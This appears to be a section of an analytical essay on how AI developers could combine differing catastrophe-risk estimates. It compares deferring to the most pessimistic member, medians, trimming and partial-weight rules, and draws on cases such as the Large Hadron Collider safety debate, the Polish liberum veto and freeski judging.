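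Another objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists several, including Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Like the *Challenger* warning, these cases are famous because the dissenter was right. A commenter on the post argues, more convincingly, that people who all take their opinion from the same guru count for little more than the guru. If A, B, C and D all relied on one safety report, E may be disagreeing with only one source.

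### Comparing the maximum with the median

The choice between the highest estimate and the median depends on whether developers make separate mistakes or the same one. A simple model with invented figures shows how much.

Suppose five developers each estimate the risk of a step, and the risk threshold is 3%, or −3.48 in log-odds. Each estimate's log-odds equal the true log-odds plus a shared bias and an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true risk is 1%, or −4.60 in log-odds, and there is no shared bias, each estimate has a 13.2% chance of exceeding the threshold. A group that uses the maximum estimate holds back if at least one of the five exceeds the threshold, which has a probability of 1 − 0.868^5, or 51%. If the group uses the median instead, it holds back only when at least three do, and the probability falls to 1.9%.

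The table gives the probability of the wrong decision in four situations. A shared bias of −1.5 makes a true risk of 10% look like 2.4% to a typical developer. The last column shows a group that uses the median but lowers its threshold to 1%.

| True risk | Shared bias | Wrong decision | Maximum, 3% threshold | Median, 3% threshold | Median, 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | Hold back | 51% | 1.9% | 50% |
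| 10% | None | Go ahead | 0.001% | 0.9% | 0.0006% |
| 1% | −1.5 | Hold back | 2.2% | Under 0.001% | 0.3% |
| 10% | −1.5 | Go ahead | 7% | 66% | 4.7% |

If the developers' errors are independent, the median is clearly better. It rarely makes either mistake, while the maximum blocks about half of the steps that are safe enough to take. If the developers share a bias towards optimism, the median lets through two-thirds of the steps that carry a 10% risk, because three developers who underestimate the risk make the median too low even when the other two overestimate it. Davis calls shared bias "a different, and harder, problem" than the unilateralist's curse.

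Shared optimism is quite likely among AI developers, who mostly profit from going ahead and chose to enter the industry. To see how likely it must be to justify using the maximum, suppose half of all steps carry a 1% risk and half carry 10%. With the values from the original example, wrongly holding back loses 2 and wrongly going ahead loses 7. The maximum then does better on average than the median if the probability of a shared bias of this size is above about 18%.

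However, the rule in the last column makes fewer mistakes than the maximum in every row. The maximum protects against shared optimism because it is on average 1.16 too high in log-odds, which offsets most of the bias. Lowering the threshold from 3% to 1% has nearly the same effect, and the median varies less because it doesn't depend on any one person's error. So a group that worries about shared optimism would do better to keep the median and lower the threshold. The maximum has an advantage only if the most pessimistic developer tends to know more than the others, as the *Challenger* engineers did, rather than just having the largest error. The model assumes that all five developers are equally well informed, so it can't show how often that happens.

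### The Large Hadron Collider

In 2008, a few critics warned that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN was about to switch on, could destroy the Earth. Some theories with extra dimensions of space implied that it might create microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected any such black holes to evaporate at once by emitting Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed.

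*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) gives a detailed account critical of CERN. William Unruh, a physicist whose work had helped establish Hawking radiation, co-wrote a 2004 paper that called the radiation's existence in real black holes an open question. When critics of CERN's collider cited the paper, he said they had missed his point, and that physics would have to be really weird for black holes not to evaporate. Otto Rössler, a pioneer of chaos theory, calculated that a black hole might destroy the Earth a little over five years after the first full-energy collisions. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga claimed only that some risk remained, and suggested raising the energy gradually. A United States court dismissed a lawsuit by opponents for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the physics.

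CERN's main reply was that cosmic rays had already caused equally energetic collisions without destroying the Earth. According to Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, cosmic rays with at least the collider's energy have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10^22 times, equivalent to about 100,000 complete runs of the collider's programme. This argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked for stars dense enough to stop a fast black hole. They found eight suitable white dwarfs, all of which had survived.

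The conclusions became more confident as the work moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues, including Mangano, wrote in their review that such black holes "present no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then said, without new evidence, that the review excluded any possibility of danger. At least four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, so shared optimism is a reasonable worry.

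Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take a very low estimate from such a review at face value. A review gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. The chance of a flawed argument may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers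 are never retracted.

A real example comes from an earlier collider, at Brookhaven on Long Island. An influential analysis put the risk of one kind of disaster there at less than two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a large risk, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

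The same reasoning applies to a figure Mangano gave in a talk at Oxford. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. The probability may be that low if the physics is right, but no one can be that certain they haven't made a mistake.

Ord and colleagues use a limit of 1,000 expected deaths to illustrate the risk from the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, this gives a risk threshold of about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was one in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it unwise to assume this without a substantial argument. The physicists had part of such an argument, since a disaster required several unlikely things at once. Ellis and colleagues note that under Einstein's theory of gravity the collider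 couldn't make black holes at all. If extra dimensions made them possible, a disaster would still require that they not evaporate, that they lose their electric charge, and that they grow quickly without having destroyed the white dwarfs.

With a threshold this low, a deferral rule would give almost any critic a veto. Rössler and Plaga both published arguments about this particular machine, so they would meet the requirement that estimates be supported. If either of them put the risk at one in a million, the group would hold back. Even someone who considered Rössler's calculation almost certainly wrong would have to hold back if they gave it a one in a million chance of being right.

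Ord and colleagues' formula can also lower a high estimate. For example, the five developers' step might carry a 1% risk if E's argument is unsound. With that figure, the overall risk is below 3% only if the argument has less than about an 11% chance of being sound, which is close to the weight at which E's estimate tipped the average.

The collider first ran at close to full energy in 2015, so Rössler's five years have passed without a disaster. This counts against his calculation, but it is little evidence against a one in a million risk, because there would almost certainly have been no disaster even if the risk was real. It also doesn't test Giddings and Mangano's worst case for a universe with one extra dimension, in which a stable black hole would take at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

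The critics never had a veto, but the doubts about Hawking radiation still improved the safety case. CERN's 2003 review had relied on evaporation, while the 2008 review relied mainly on the cosmic rays and dense stars. Giddings and Mangano replied to Plaga within 19 days, but according to Johnson they never answered Plaga's second argument, that black holes smaller than they had assumed might pass through a white dwarf. A right to a public answer would have been more useful to Plaga than to a critic with a weak argument, whereas a veto would have been equally useful to both.

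### Why a rival might exaggerate

All of the critics may have believed what they said, but a developer who could stop a competitor by reporting a high number would have a reason to report one whatever it believed. A pause stops whoever is about to take the step. A company several months behind may have nothing ready for the pause to cover, so it can keep training smaller models and copying what the leader has published.

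Suppose a step carries a 1% risk and is therefore worth +2 to everyone, but would also let its developer win customers from a lagging rival, who counts this loss as 3. The rival agrees that the step is safe enough, but is better off by 1 if the group holds back. Under the deferral rule, it can block the step by reporting a risk of 3.1%, which is not an outlandish estimate.

In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which rules for choosing a point on a line are strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can ever get a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences. Weymark (2011) restates his results in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*. Moulin assumed that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite point on the line and, on either side of it, prefers points closer to it. He looked at rules that use only the favourite points,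 treat everyone alike and never choose a result when everyone prefers another. He proved that every strategy-proof rule of this kind takes the median of the n points people report and n − 1 ballots fixed in advance.

Five developers need four fixed ballots. With two at 0% and two at 100%, the result is the ordinary median of the developers' estimates. With all four at 100%, the middle of the nine numbers is the developers' highest estimate, so the maximum is strategy-proof as well. The mean isn't, because if E wants the group to adopt 20%, E can get that result by reporting 96.4%. Under the maximum, E can report 20%. C, who would like the group to adopt 1%, can't lower the maximum by changing its report.

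However, this only protects against members who want the group's figure to be as close as possible to their own honest estimate. The lagging rival wants the group to hold back, so its favourite point might be 100%. Reporting 100% would then be truthful in Moulin's sense, because the theorem concerns what people want, not what they believe. Taking the maximum would give the rival what it wants, but taking the median wouldn't. If A, whose estimate is the lowest, reported 100% instead of 0.1%, the median would only rise from 1% to 2%, and the group would still go ahead. A would need help from B, C or D to stop it.

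In the model above, if one developer always reports 100%, the maximum blocks every step with a 1% risk, while the median blocks 8.7% of them. But developers can also deliberately understate the risk, and more of them have a reason to. If two of the five always report zero, the median lets through 27% of the steps with a 10% risk, and the maximum only 0.1%. One developer who wants to stop the others can therefore manipulate the deferral rule very easily, while those who want to go ahead would find it very hard.

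Critics have accused AI developers of raising alarms for commercial reasons. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He set up his own AI company the same month, and critics said he wanted time to catch up. But he had been warning about AI in public since 2014, and other signatories, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had no competing product.

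In October 2025, David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that would hurt start-ups. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that the California law the company had supported exempted businesses with annual revenue below $500 million. A leading company gains from rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow, while a company that is behind gains from a pause. Either company's warning could be both sincere and good for its business.

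Outsiders will rarely be able to tell whether a developer's pessimism is sincere. Bostrom and colleagues note that countries often defend their vetoes in the United Nations Security Council by appealing to the common good. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a draft resolution condemning Israeli settlements, saying it would impede peace talks. Similarly, in the medieval account of the myth, people believed that the giantess who refused to weep for Baldr was really Loki, who had arranged his death.

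A veto also gives outsiders a reason to bribe whoever holds it. From the mid-17th century, any deputy in the parliament of Poland-Lithuania could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, a right known as the liberum veto. Neighbouring powers bribed deputies to use it. During the 30-year reign of Augustus III, only one parliament managed to pass any laws. The constitution of 1791 abolished the veto. The deferral rule is less drastic because an objection stops only one step. But a company or government that wanted to hold the group back would still need to win over only one member.

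### Checking objections and making them costly

A group that wants to keep the deferral rule can try to make false alarms easier to detect. The simplest way is to require members to publish their reasons, so that people outside the group can also look for mistakes. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people independently replicate the calculations and a separate team look for faults in an assessment. They also suggest checking a method against smaller, more common accidents. If E's argument implies that a certain type of model should often escape its developer's control in minor ways, the group can check how often that has happened.

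Published reasons are most useful against honest mistakes. They help less against a rival who can pay a capable researcher to write a plausible argument, particularly when there is little evidence to refute it with. Some reasons are also too dangerous to publish. Bostrom and colleagues point out that sharing information may itself be the act whose safety is in dispute. An objection that explains how a model could help someone build a weapon would have to go to a few trusted people instead.

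Evaluators with inside access could be those people. They could also check whether the objecting company acts on the risk estimate it reports. If it reports a 20% risk from a rival's training run while preparing a similar run, or uses 1% in its internal plans, the group has good reason to reject its report. But evaluators can't confirm that 20% is correct, and a careful company would keep its real estimate out of its documents. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised are meant to examine each company's safety, not the sincerity of its warnings about others, and thezvi's complaint about incomplete access suggests that companies would resist the wider role.

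The group could instead make the objector pause too. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar question of fairness, in which four countries agree to vote on a geoengineering project and abide by the result, while a fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever happens. They suggest that the four may be justified in excluding the fifth, since it wouldn't be making the sacrifice it asked of them. A developer that blocks others' training runs while continuing its own is in much the same position. In 1974, by contrast, a large group of American microbiologists worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, agreed to suspend research in their own field. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the research.

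A compulsory pause deters liars more than honest pessimists because an honest pessimist gains more from stopping the step. In the earlier example, the lagging rival gains 1 from a false alarm, so it would keep quiet if it lost 2 by pausing. E values the step at −17 and would readily accept that loss. But the same loss would also deter anyone whose honest estimate was between 3% and 5%, since they would expect to lose less than 2 if the step went ahead. This would in effect raise the group's risk threshold to 5%.

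The pause also has to burden the rival. If it covered only steps like the one in dispute, a company far behind would have nothing to stop. So it would have to cover the work that lets the company catch up, such as training models above a certain size, and inside evaluators would have to verify that this work had stopped. Setting the size is difficult, because a pause on all large training runs might barely affect a conglomerate with other income but could bankrupt a company that makes only AI. Independent researchers have no training runs to pause, so the group would have to either exclude their estimates or let them object without giving anything up, in which case a rival could object through one of them.

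## Trimming extreme estimates

A group can require more than one objection to block a step, instead of discouraging objections. It can do this by trimming, which means removing the most extreme estimates before applying a decision rule. If the group drops the k highest catastrophe estimates and applies Gamma-maximin to the rest, the (k + 1)th most pessimistic developer decides, so blocking a step takes k + 1 objectors.

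Dropping E's 20% from the five developers' estimates leaves 2% as the highest. The lowest expected value of going ahead rises from −17 to +1, so the group goes ahead.

| Highest estimates dropped | Who decides | Lowest expected value of going ahead | Objectors needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | E, 20% | −17 | 1 |
| 1 | D, 2% | +1 | 2 |
| 2 | C, 1% | +2 | 3 |
| 3 | B, 0.5% | +2.5 | 4 |
| 4 | A, 0.1% | +2.9 | 5 |

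Dropping the two most pessimistic estimates is the same as using the median. Dropping four lets the most optimistic developer decide, as happens when each developer acts alone. In the previous section's error model, dropping one estimate cuts the chance of wrongly blocking a 1% step from 51% to 13%, but under shared optimism it raises the chance of taking a 10% step from 7% to 32%.

Trimming is coarse in a group of five because dropping one estimate discards a fifth of the members' views, compared with a fiftieth in a group of fifty. Dropping E's estimate lowers the group's figure from 20% to 2%. If the group finds E too worried and D too relaxed, it cannot reach a figure in between by trimming.

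*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proves how much protection trimming gives in a related problem, where a machine must act on several moral theories and gives each a credence, or degree of acceptance. The paper calls a rule fanatical if theories with little credence can always determine the choice by making extreme enough evaluations. The counterpart of Gamma-maximin, which chooses the action whose lowest evaluation is highest, is fanatical however small the credence. A mean that trims a share k from each end is protected against minorities with a total credence of up to k, but not against larger ones, while the median is protected against every minority. The paper's method drops a theory only if all of its credence fits within the share to be trimmed, so a 10% trim would remove none of five equally weighted developers, who each hold 20%.

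### One end or both

Under Gamma-maximin, trimming both ends leads to the same decision about the step as dropping only E's 20%, though it sounds more even-handed, because A's 0.1% never affected that decision. Low estimates do affect the result under rules that average. Dropping E lowers the mean from 4.72% to 0.9%, and dropping A as well raises it to about 1.17%, so the group goes ahead either way.

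When developers disagree about which option is dangerous, no single developer has the highest risk estimate for every option, so the group has to choose between trimming the extreme estimates for each option and excluding a developer's estimates altogether. Suppose a third developer, C, joins A and B in the earlier choice between going ahead, releasing in stages and holding back.

| Option | A | B | C | Highest | Second highest |
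|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 20% | 1% | 3% | 20% | 3% |
| Staged release | 10% | 9% | 3% | 10% | 9% |
| Hold back | 1% | 15% | 2% | 15% | 2% |

Without trimming, Gamma-maximin picks the staged release. If the group drops the highest estimate for each option, it holds back, and staging goes from the best option to the worst. This happens because staging was attractive for avoiding A's 20% and B's 15%, and trimming removes both estimates. If the group instead drops all of A's estimates because 20% is the highest figure in the table, the remaining worst cases are 3%, 9% and 15%, and the group goes ahead. Members who know one another's estimates could pick the version of trimming that gives the result they want, so the group should agree on a version before sharing estimates.

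### Evidence from economic forecasts

The best-known evidence for trimming comes from forecasts that can be checked against outcomes. In *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014) studied the linear opinion pool, which averages forecasters' probability distributions. When the forecasters disagree widely, the average tends to be underconfident, meaning it spreads probability over too wide a range. Exterior trimming narrows the range by removing the forecasts with the highest and lowest means before averaging. Using data from the US and European Surveys of Professional Forecasters, Jose and colleagues found that trimmed pools can outperform the ordinary average.

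However, the same paper recommends interior trimming, which removes the moderate forecasts and keeps the extremes, when forecasters are overconfident and too similar to one another. For the five developers, removing A and E gives a mean of 1.17%, which is a reason to go ahead, while removing B, C and D gives about 10%, which is a reason to hold back. To know which kind of trimming to use, the group would have to know whether its members are usually underconfident or overconfident about events like this one.

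Economic forecasters learn every few months how inflation or growth turned out, but the developers have no such record. According to *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, forecasters' performance on questions with known answers may not be relevant to the question at hand, and collecting data on similar questions may be impractical. Darden School of Business' *Too many expert opinions in the bunch*, a plain-language account by two of the inventors of exterior trimming, advises managers to look for sizable crowds and to choose experts using historical data, but there are only five developers and no such data on them.

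Trimming catastrophe estimates differs from trimming inflation forecasts in two further ways. Exterior trimming can correct the spread of an inflation forecast while barely moving its centre, but a catastrophe estimate is a single probability, so trimming can help only by moving it in the right direction. Also, a method used on survey forecasts needs to be accurate only on average, so it can discard one correct warning in a hundred quarters and still have an excellent record. A group facing an irreversible step can't make up for that one mistake later.

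### When members exaggerate

The other argument for trimming is that it limits a dishonest member's influence on the result. Hurley and Lior (2002), in *Combining expert judgment*, simulated a group ranking several alternatives, with some members voting strategically. On the single decision they tested, averaging the ranks after trimming compared favourably with other procedures. But they assumed that some members were strategic, so the simulation can't show whether trimming makes anyone more honest.

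Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) tested that directly in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* and found little improvement unless the trimming was extreme. In their theory, each person wants the group's number to be close to a personal target. Under a trimmed mean, people with targets below the final result report the minimum, and those with targets above it report the maximum. If the targets are 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 on a scale from 0 to 100, honest reports give a trimmed mean of 35 once the highest and lowest are dropped. Strategic reports of 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100 give 33. Everyone misreports because even a report that is dropped keeps someone else's in the average.

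They then ran an experiment with 135 students, who voted in groups of five for up to 80 rounds and earned more the closer the result was to their targets. The table shows how far the result was, on average, from what honest votes would have produced.

| Rule | Average distance from the honest result, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Mean of all five votes | 8.45 |
| Mean after dropping the highest and lowest | 9.41 |
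| Median | 2.30 |

Dropping one vote from each end made the result slightly less faithful to the students' real targets, although extreme voters exaggerated a little less. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), the published version of the study, also reports that trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the smallest one. The person who loses most from a decision is therefore worse off under trimming, which matters if that person is the one who sees a danger.

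Evidence from professional judges is more encouraging. In *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) studied 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, where judges score each run from 0 to 100. Until a rule change for the 2018/19 season, a run's result was the average of five scores. Since then, panels have usually had six judges, and the highest and lowest scores don't count. Before the change, judges scored athletes from their own country 0.365 points higher than the other judges did. Afterwards, they scored them 0.125 points higher. Neither the remaining bias nor the 0.24-point drop is statistically distinguishable from zero. Enlarging the panel could have removed at most a fifth of the original bias. In men's finals, where more was at stake, the bias fell from 0.635 to 0.105 points, a statistically significant drop, but in women's finals it hardly changed.

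The judges may have become more careful because the official results show which scores were struck out, and a judge whose scores are repeatedly struck out looks biased. Developers who estimate the risk of a few steps a year would take much longer to get that reputation. Soon after the rule change, the sport also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between scores, and the alert may have had some effect too.

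These studies all concern averages. A group that trims and then applies Gamma-maximin uses the second-highest estimate, and that rule is strategy-proof in Moulin's sense. With five developers, it is the median of their estimates and four fixed ballots, three at 100% and one at 0%. But like the plain maximum, it doesn't stop a lagging rival who simply wants a delay. If A falsely reports 100%, the group drops A's estimate instead of E's, and E's 20% blocks the step. In the error model, a developer who always reports 100% blocks every 1% step under the plain deferral rule and 43% of them when the group drops one estimate.

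A group might remove estimates for being far from the others rather than for being the highest. *Consensus Seeking*, by Franaszek and Lewandowski, studies a voting system that excludes the juror who deviates most from the average, and finds that it motivates jurors to move towards the average. That could discourage lying when everyone judges by nearly the same standards, but it also gives an honest outlier a reason to lie. If the five developers dropped any estimate more than ten times the median, E could report 9.9% instead of 20% and still block the step.

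### Dropping unreliable estimates

Trimming by rank removes E's estimate because it is the highest, however good the reasons for it. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's 1982 proposal instead removes estimates that lack support. As Weirich explains in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, a decision-maker starts with every probability function that the available information doesn't rule out, then ranks them by reliability. A function based on thorough statistical testing is more reliable than one based on guesswork. The decision-maker discards every function below some threshold and applies Gamma-maximin to the rest.

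The threshold depends on how much epistemic risk the decision-maker will accept, meaning the risk of discarding the correct probability function. A higher threshold increases this risk. Gärdenfors and Sahlin think the risk is usually extreme when the threshold is so high that only one function remains. Weirich points out that people can choose how much epistemic risk to take but not how cautious to be afterwards, because the rule always uses each option's lowest expected value.

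Suppose outside evaluators rate the support for the five estimates from 0 to 10, giving A 3, B 6, C 8, D 7 and E 4. A threshold of 5 removes A and E, and the group goes ahead. If careful tests by E then raise its rating to 9, E's estimate counts again and blocks the step. E can do this alone, whereas the second-highest rule would require another developer's estimate to be high enough to block the step too. The threshold lets a pessimist keep a veto only if the evidence is good, which is what the group wanted from trimming.

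The difficulty lies in assigning the ratings. If A to D assign them, they can exclude E's estimate by calling its evidence weak. Evaluators may be more impartial, but the decision could still depend on whether they give E 4.9 or 5.1. A natural basis for the ratings would be the total strength of evidence behind an estimate, which Lohn recommends asking experts about. But for an unprecedented step, the evidence for A's 0.1% may be as weak as the evidence for E's 20%, and a threshold strict enough to exclude one estimate might exclude them all.

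Weirich explores dropping the threshold and instead counting the riskiness of acting on unreliable probabilities as part of an option's outcome, which lowers the option's value. Any option that is then E-admissible is permissible. This would give the five developers little protection, because A values going ahead at +2.9, and going ahead stays permissible unless the penalty for its riskiness is at least that large.

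The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a more mechanical test in 2007. Their decision-maker calculates how probable the observed data were under each theory, and discards any theory for which that probability is less than a fixed fraction of the highest. Suppose E's theory implies a minor loss of control in 20% of small trial releases, while A's implies one in 0.1%. The probability of ten trials without an incident is then about 11% under E's theory and 99% under A's. The ratio is 0.11, so the decision-maker keeps E's theory if the required fraction is one tenth and discards it if the fraction is one fifth. This at least replaces opinions about E with a calculation. But the test needs data for which the theories make different predictions, and if E predicts trouble only at a level of capability that no model has reached, successful trials of weaker models don't count against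 E.

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors suggested a similar rule for AI systems. A system would consider the theories that remain plausible given its data and refuse an action if a pessimistic one among them gave that action too high a probability of harm. As with the developers, the outcome depends on how implausible a theory has to be before the system may ignore it.

### Larger sets for higher stakes

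Hill argues that how many estimates to keep should depend on the decision. He represents beliefs by a series of credal sets, each inside the next. The smallest set supports precise judgements that the group holds with little confidence, and the largest supports only vague ones that it holds with great confidence. A second element, the function D, assigns one of these sets to each decision, with larger sets for higher stakes. The group then chooses the option f that maximises

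min E_p(f), taken over every p in D(f).

The five developers might use the range from 0.5% to 2% for ordinary decisions and the full range from 0.1% to 20% for the gravest ones. In a small, recoverable version of their step, success is worth +0.3 and failure −9.7. Both values are a tenth of those in the catastrophic version, so the risk threshold is still 3%. Under Gamma-maximin with a fixed set, the group therefore makes the same decision about both versions. Under Hill's rule, it takes the small step, whose lowest expected value over the narrower range is +0.1, but not the catastrophic one, because the full range includes E's estimate.

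The rule thus undoes trimming in the cases that worry the group most. Hill can answer the earlier complaint about counting the size of the harm twice by saying that the risk threshold reflects how bad the catastrophe would be, while the choice of set reflects how sure the group wants to be before relying on a judgement. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that an extinction-level step requires a set wide enough to include E, so somebody still has to choose D.

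The approach usefully separates beliefs from willingness to bear uncertainty, which a single credal set can mix together. Experts could supply the nested sets, and governments could choose D. The experts would only need to rank the estimates by confidence, which is easier than rating each one numerically.

### The lone dissenter who is right

The main objection to trimming is that the most pessimistic developer may be right, and may be alone because nobody else has seen the evidence. Before the *Challenger* launch, five engineers objected, but they all worked for Thiokol, so a rule requiring objections from two companies would have excluded theirs.

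Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives the statistical version of this worry. Medians and trimmed means always lie between the lowest and highest forecasts, but if forecasters have different information, the group should ideally combine the information itself. Piccione and Rubinstein's *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* shows that people underestimate the combined strength of two weak signs of a rare event. Suppose everyone starts at 0.1%, and two developers each find independent evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 20. Each reports about 2%, but together their findings multiply the odds by 400 and raise the probability to about 29%. The deferral rule and every form of trimming would let this step go ahead, because no single developer has enough evidence to object.

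A defender of trimming can reply that the dissenter should disclose her evidence. If it is good, others will raise their estimates, and she will no longer be alone. The example supports this reply. Suppose E would have said 1% without a test result that only E has seen. The result raised E's estimate to 20%, which means it multiplied the odds of catastrophe by about 25. If the others give it the same weight, D's estimate rises to 34%, C's to 20%, B's to 11% and A's to 2.4%. Four of the five then object, which is enough to block the step even if the group uses the median. If the group drops only one estimate, E only has to persuade D, and evidence that multiplies D's odds by about 1.5 is enough.

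The reply is weaker when the dissent rests on judgement. An engineer with long experience of a system may see that something is wrong without having a result that shows it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, months of argument changed few participants' minds, so developers with different views of AI may interpret the same test result differently. Those who profit from the step may also dismiss the evidence, as Thiokol's managers did.

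Sometimes E can't show the other developers her evidence because it is dangerous or commercially valuable. Evaluators the other developers trust could examine the evidence in confidence and tell the group how far to move the estimates, but they would need time. If E gets a test result on Monday and a release is due on Tuesday, trimming would let the release go ahead before anyone had checked the result. The group could prevent this by waiting a short, fixed time before dropping a lone objector's estimate, though a rival could use this rule to hold up a release.

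## Giving the most pessimistic estimate partial weight

A partial-weight rule is the obvious compromise between trimming the highest estimate, so that it no longer affects the decision, and deferring to it, so that it decides alone. E's 20% still counts against the step, but the other four estimates count too. The rule works reasonably well if every developer is honest, but it protects the group from an alarmist much less than one would expect from its small weights.

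### The Hurwicz rule

The Hurwicz rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951, mixes an option's worst expected value with its best. It gives an option d the score

α min E_p(d) + (1 − α) max E_p(d),

where the minimum and maximum are over the credal set and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 1, the rule is Gamma-maximin. For the five developers, going ahead scores −17α + 2.9(1 − α), or 2.9 − 19.9α, and holding back scores 0. The group therefore holds back once α exceeds 14.6%.

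Hill points out that the rule can explain the preferences about urns that Gamma-maximin gets wrong. If you know nothing about the unknown urn, a $100 bet on one colour from it scores $100 × (1 − α). The same bet on the known urn is worth $50 with two equally common colours and $10 with ten. If α is between 0.5 and 0.9, you prefer the known urn when there are two colours and the unknown urn when there are ten.

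The rule's main weakness is that it ignores every estimate between the lowest and the highest. Suppose α is 10%, so the group goes ahead. If B, C and D all raised their estimates to 15%, the score wouldn't change. The group would still go ahead, only because of A's estimate of 0.1%, even though the other four members thought the risk was at least five times the threshold.

### Contaminating the median

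A group could instead start from its median estimate and allow for some chance that the median is wrong. Statisticians call this a contamination model. If p₀ is the median developer's probability function, the credal set contains every mixture

(1 − ε)p₀ + εq,

where ε is the size of the contamination and q is any probability function in some set Q. The group then applies Gamma-maximin to the mixtures.

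The value of ε above which the group holds back depends heavily on the choice of Q. If Q contains only the five developers' views, the worst q is E's, and going ahead has a lowest expected value of 2(1 − ε) − 17ε. This is negative when ε is above 10.5%, so the group then holds back. If Q contains every possible distribution, the worst q makes catastrophe certain, the lowest expected value is 2(1 − ε) − 97ε, and the group holds back when ε is above 2.0%.

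The second version uses E's figure only to find the median. With a median of m and a risk threshold of t, the group goes ahead if m is below (t − ε)/(1 − ε). An ε of 2% lowers the threshold for the median from 3% to about 1%, which is almost exactly the rule that made fewer mistakes than the maximum in every row of the earlier error model. E can't change the result by reporting 100% instead of 20%, but a developer below the median still could by reporting a figure above it.

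### The smooth ambiguity model

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule in 2005 that uses all five estimates. Each developer i gets a weight μ_i, which is the group's probability that i is right. If E_i(d) is the expected value of option d according to developer i, the group chooses the option with the highest

Σ μ_i φ(E_i(d)).

The function φ rises more and more slowly, so an expected loss under one developer's view lowers an option's overall value more than an equal expected gain under another's raises it. This makes the group averse to ambiguity. If φ were a straight line, the rule would be an ordinary weighted average.

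A convenient choice is φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a larger a means more aversion. Suppose E has a weight of 5% and the others have 23.75% each. With no aversion, going ahead is worth about +1.1. The group decides against going ahead once a reaches about 0.08. At that level of aversion, if one of two equally credible developers expected a gain of 5 from some option, the group would accept it only if the other expected a loss of less than about 3.6.

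| Weight on E | Aversion at which the group starts to hold back |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.011 |
| Above 11% | 0 |

The size of a depends on the units of value. If the developers multiplied all their values by ten, they would have to divide a by ten to keep the same attitude.

Hill explains that economists like this model because it separates beliefs, which determine the weights, from the willingness to bear uncertainty, which determines φ. He also reports the criticism that the model treats the developers' beliefs as precise probabilities, even though the case for caution was that they have too little evidence. The model then relies on φ, which is a matter of taste, to make up for the missing evidence.

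### A set of weights

If the group can't agree on one weight for each developer, it can use a range of them. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2011), in *Aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, study a rule that scores an option by

min Σ λ_i J_i(d), taken over every λ in Λ.

Here J_i(d) is developer i's own valuation of the option, λ is a list of weights that add up to 1, and Λ is the set of lists the group considers reasonable. If Λ contains one list, the rule is a weighted average of the valuations, and if it contains every possible list, E decides. The precautionary argument's example, which gave E a weight between 1% and 10%, was a rule of this kind. If the other developers share the remaining weight equally, the verdict changes when the top of E's range passes 11.0%.

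The rule can reflect how many people hold a view, which the full credal set can't. In an example from Crès and colleagues, nine experts put an event at 40% and one puts it at 10%. If each expert's weight must lie between 5% and 15%, the combined estimate ranges from 35.5% to 38.5%. If nine had said 10% and one 40%, it would range from 11.5% to 14.5%.

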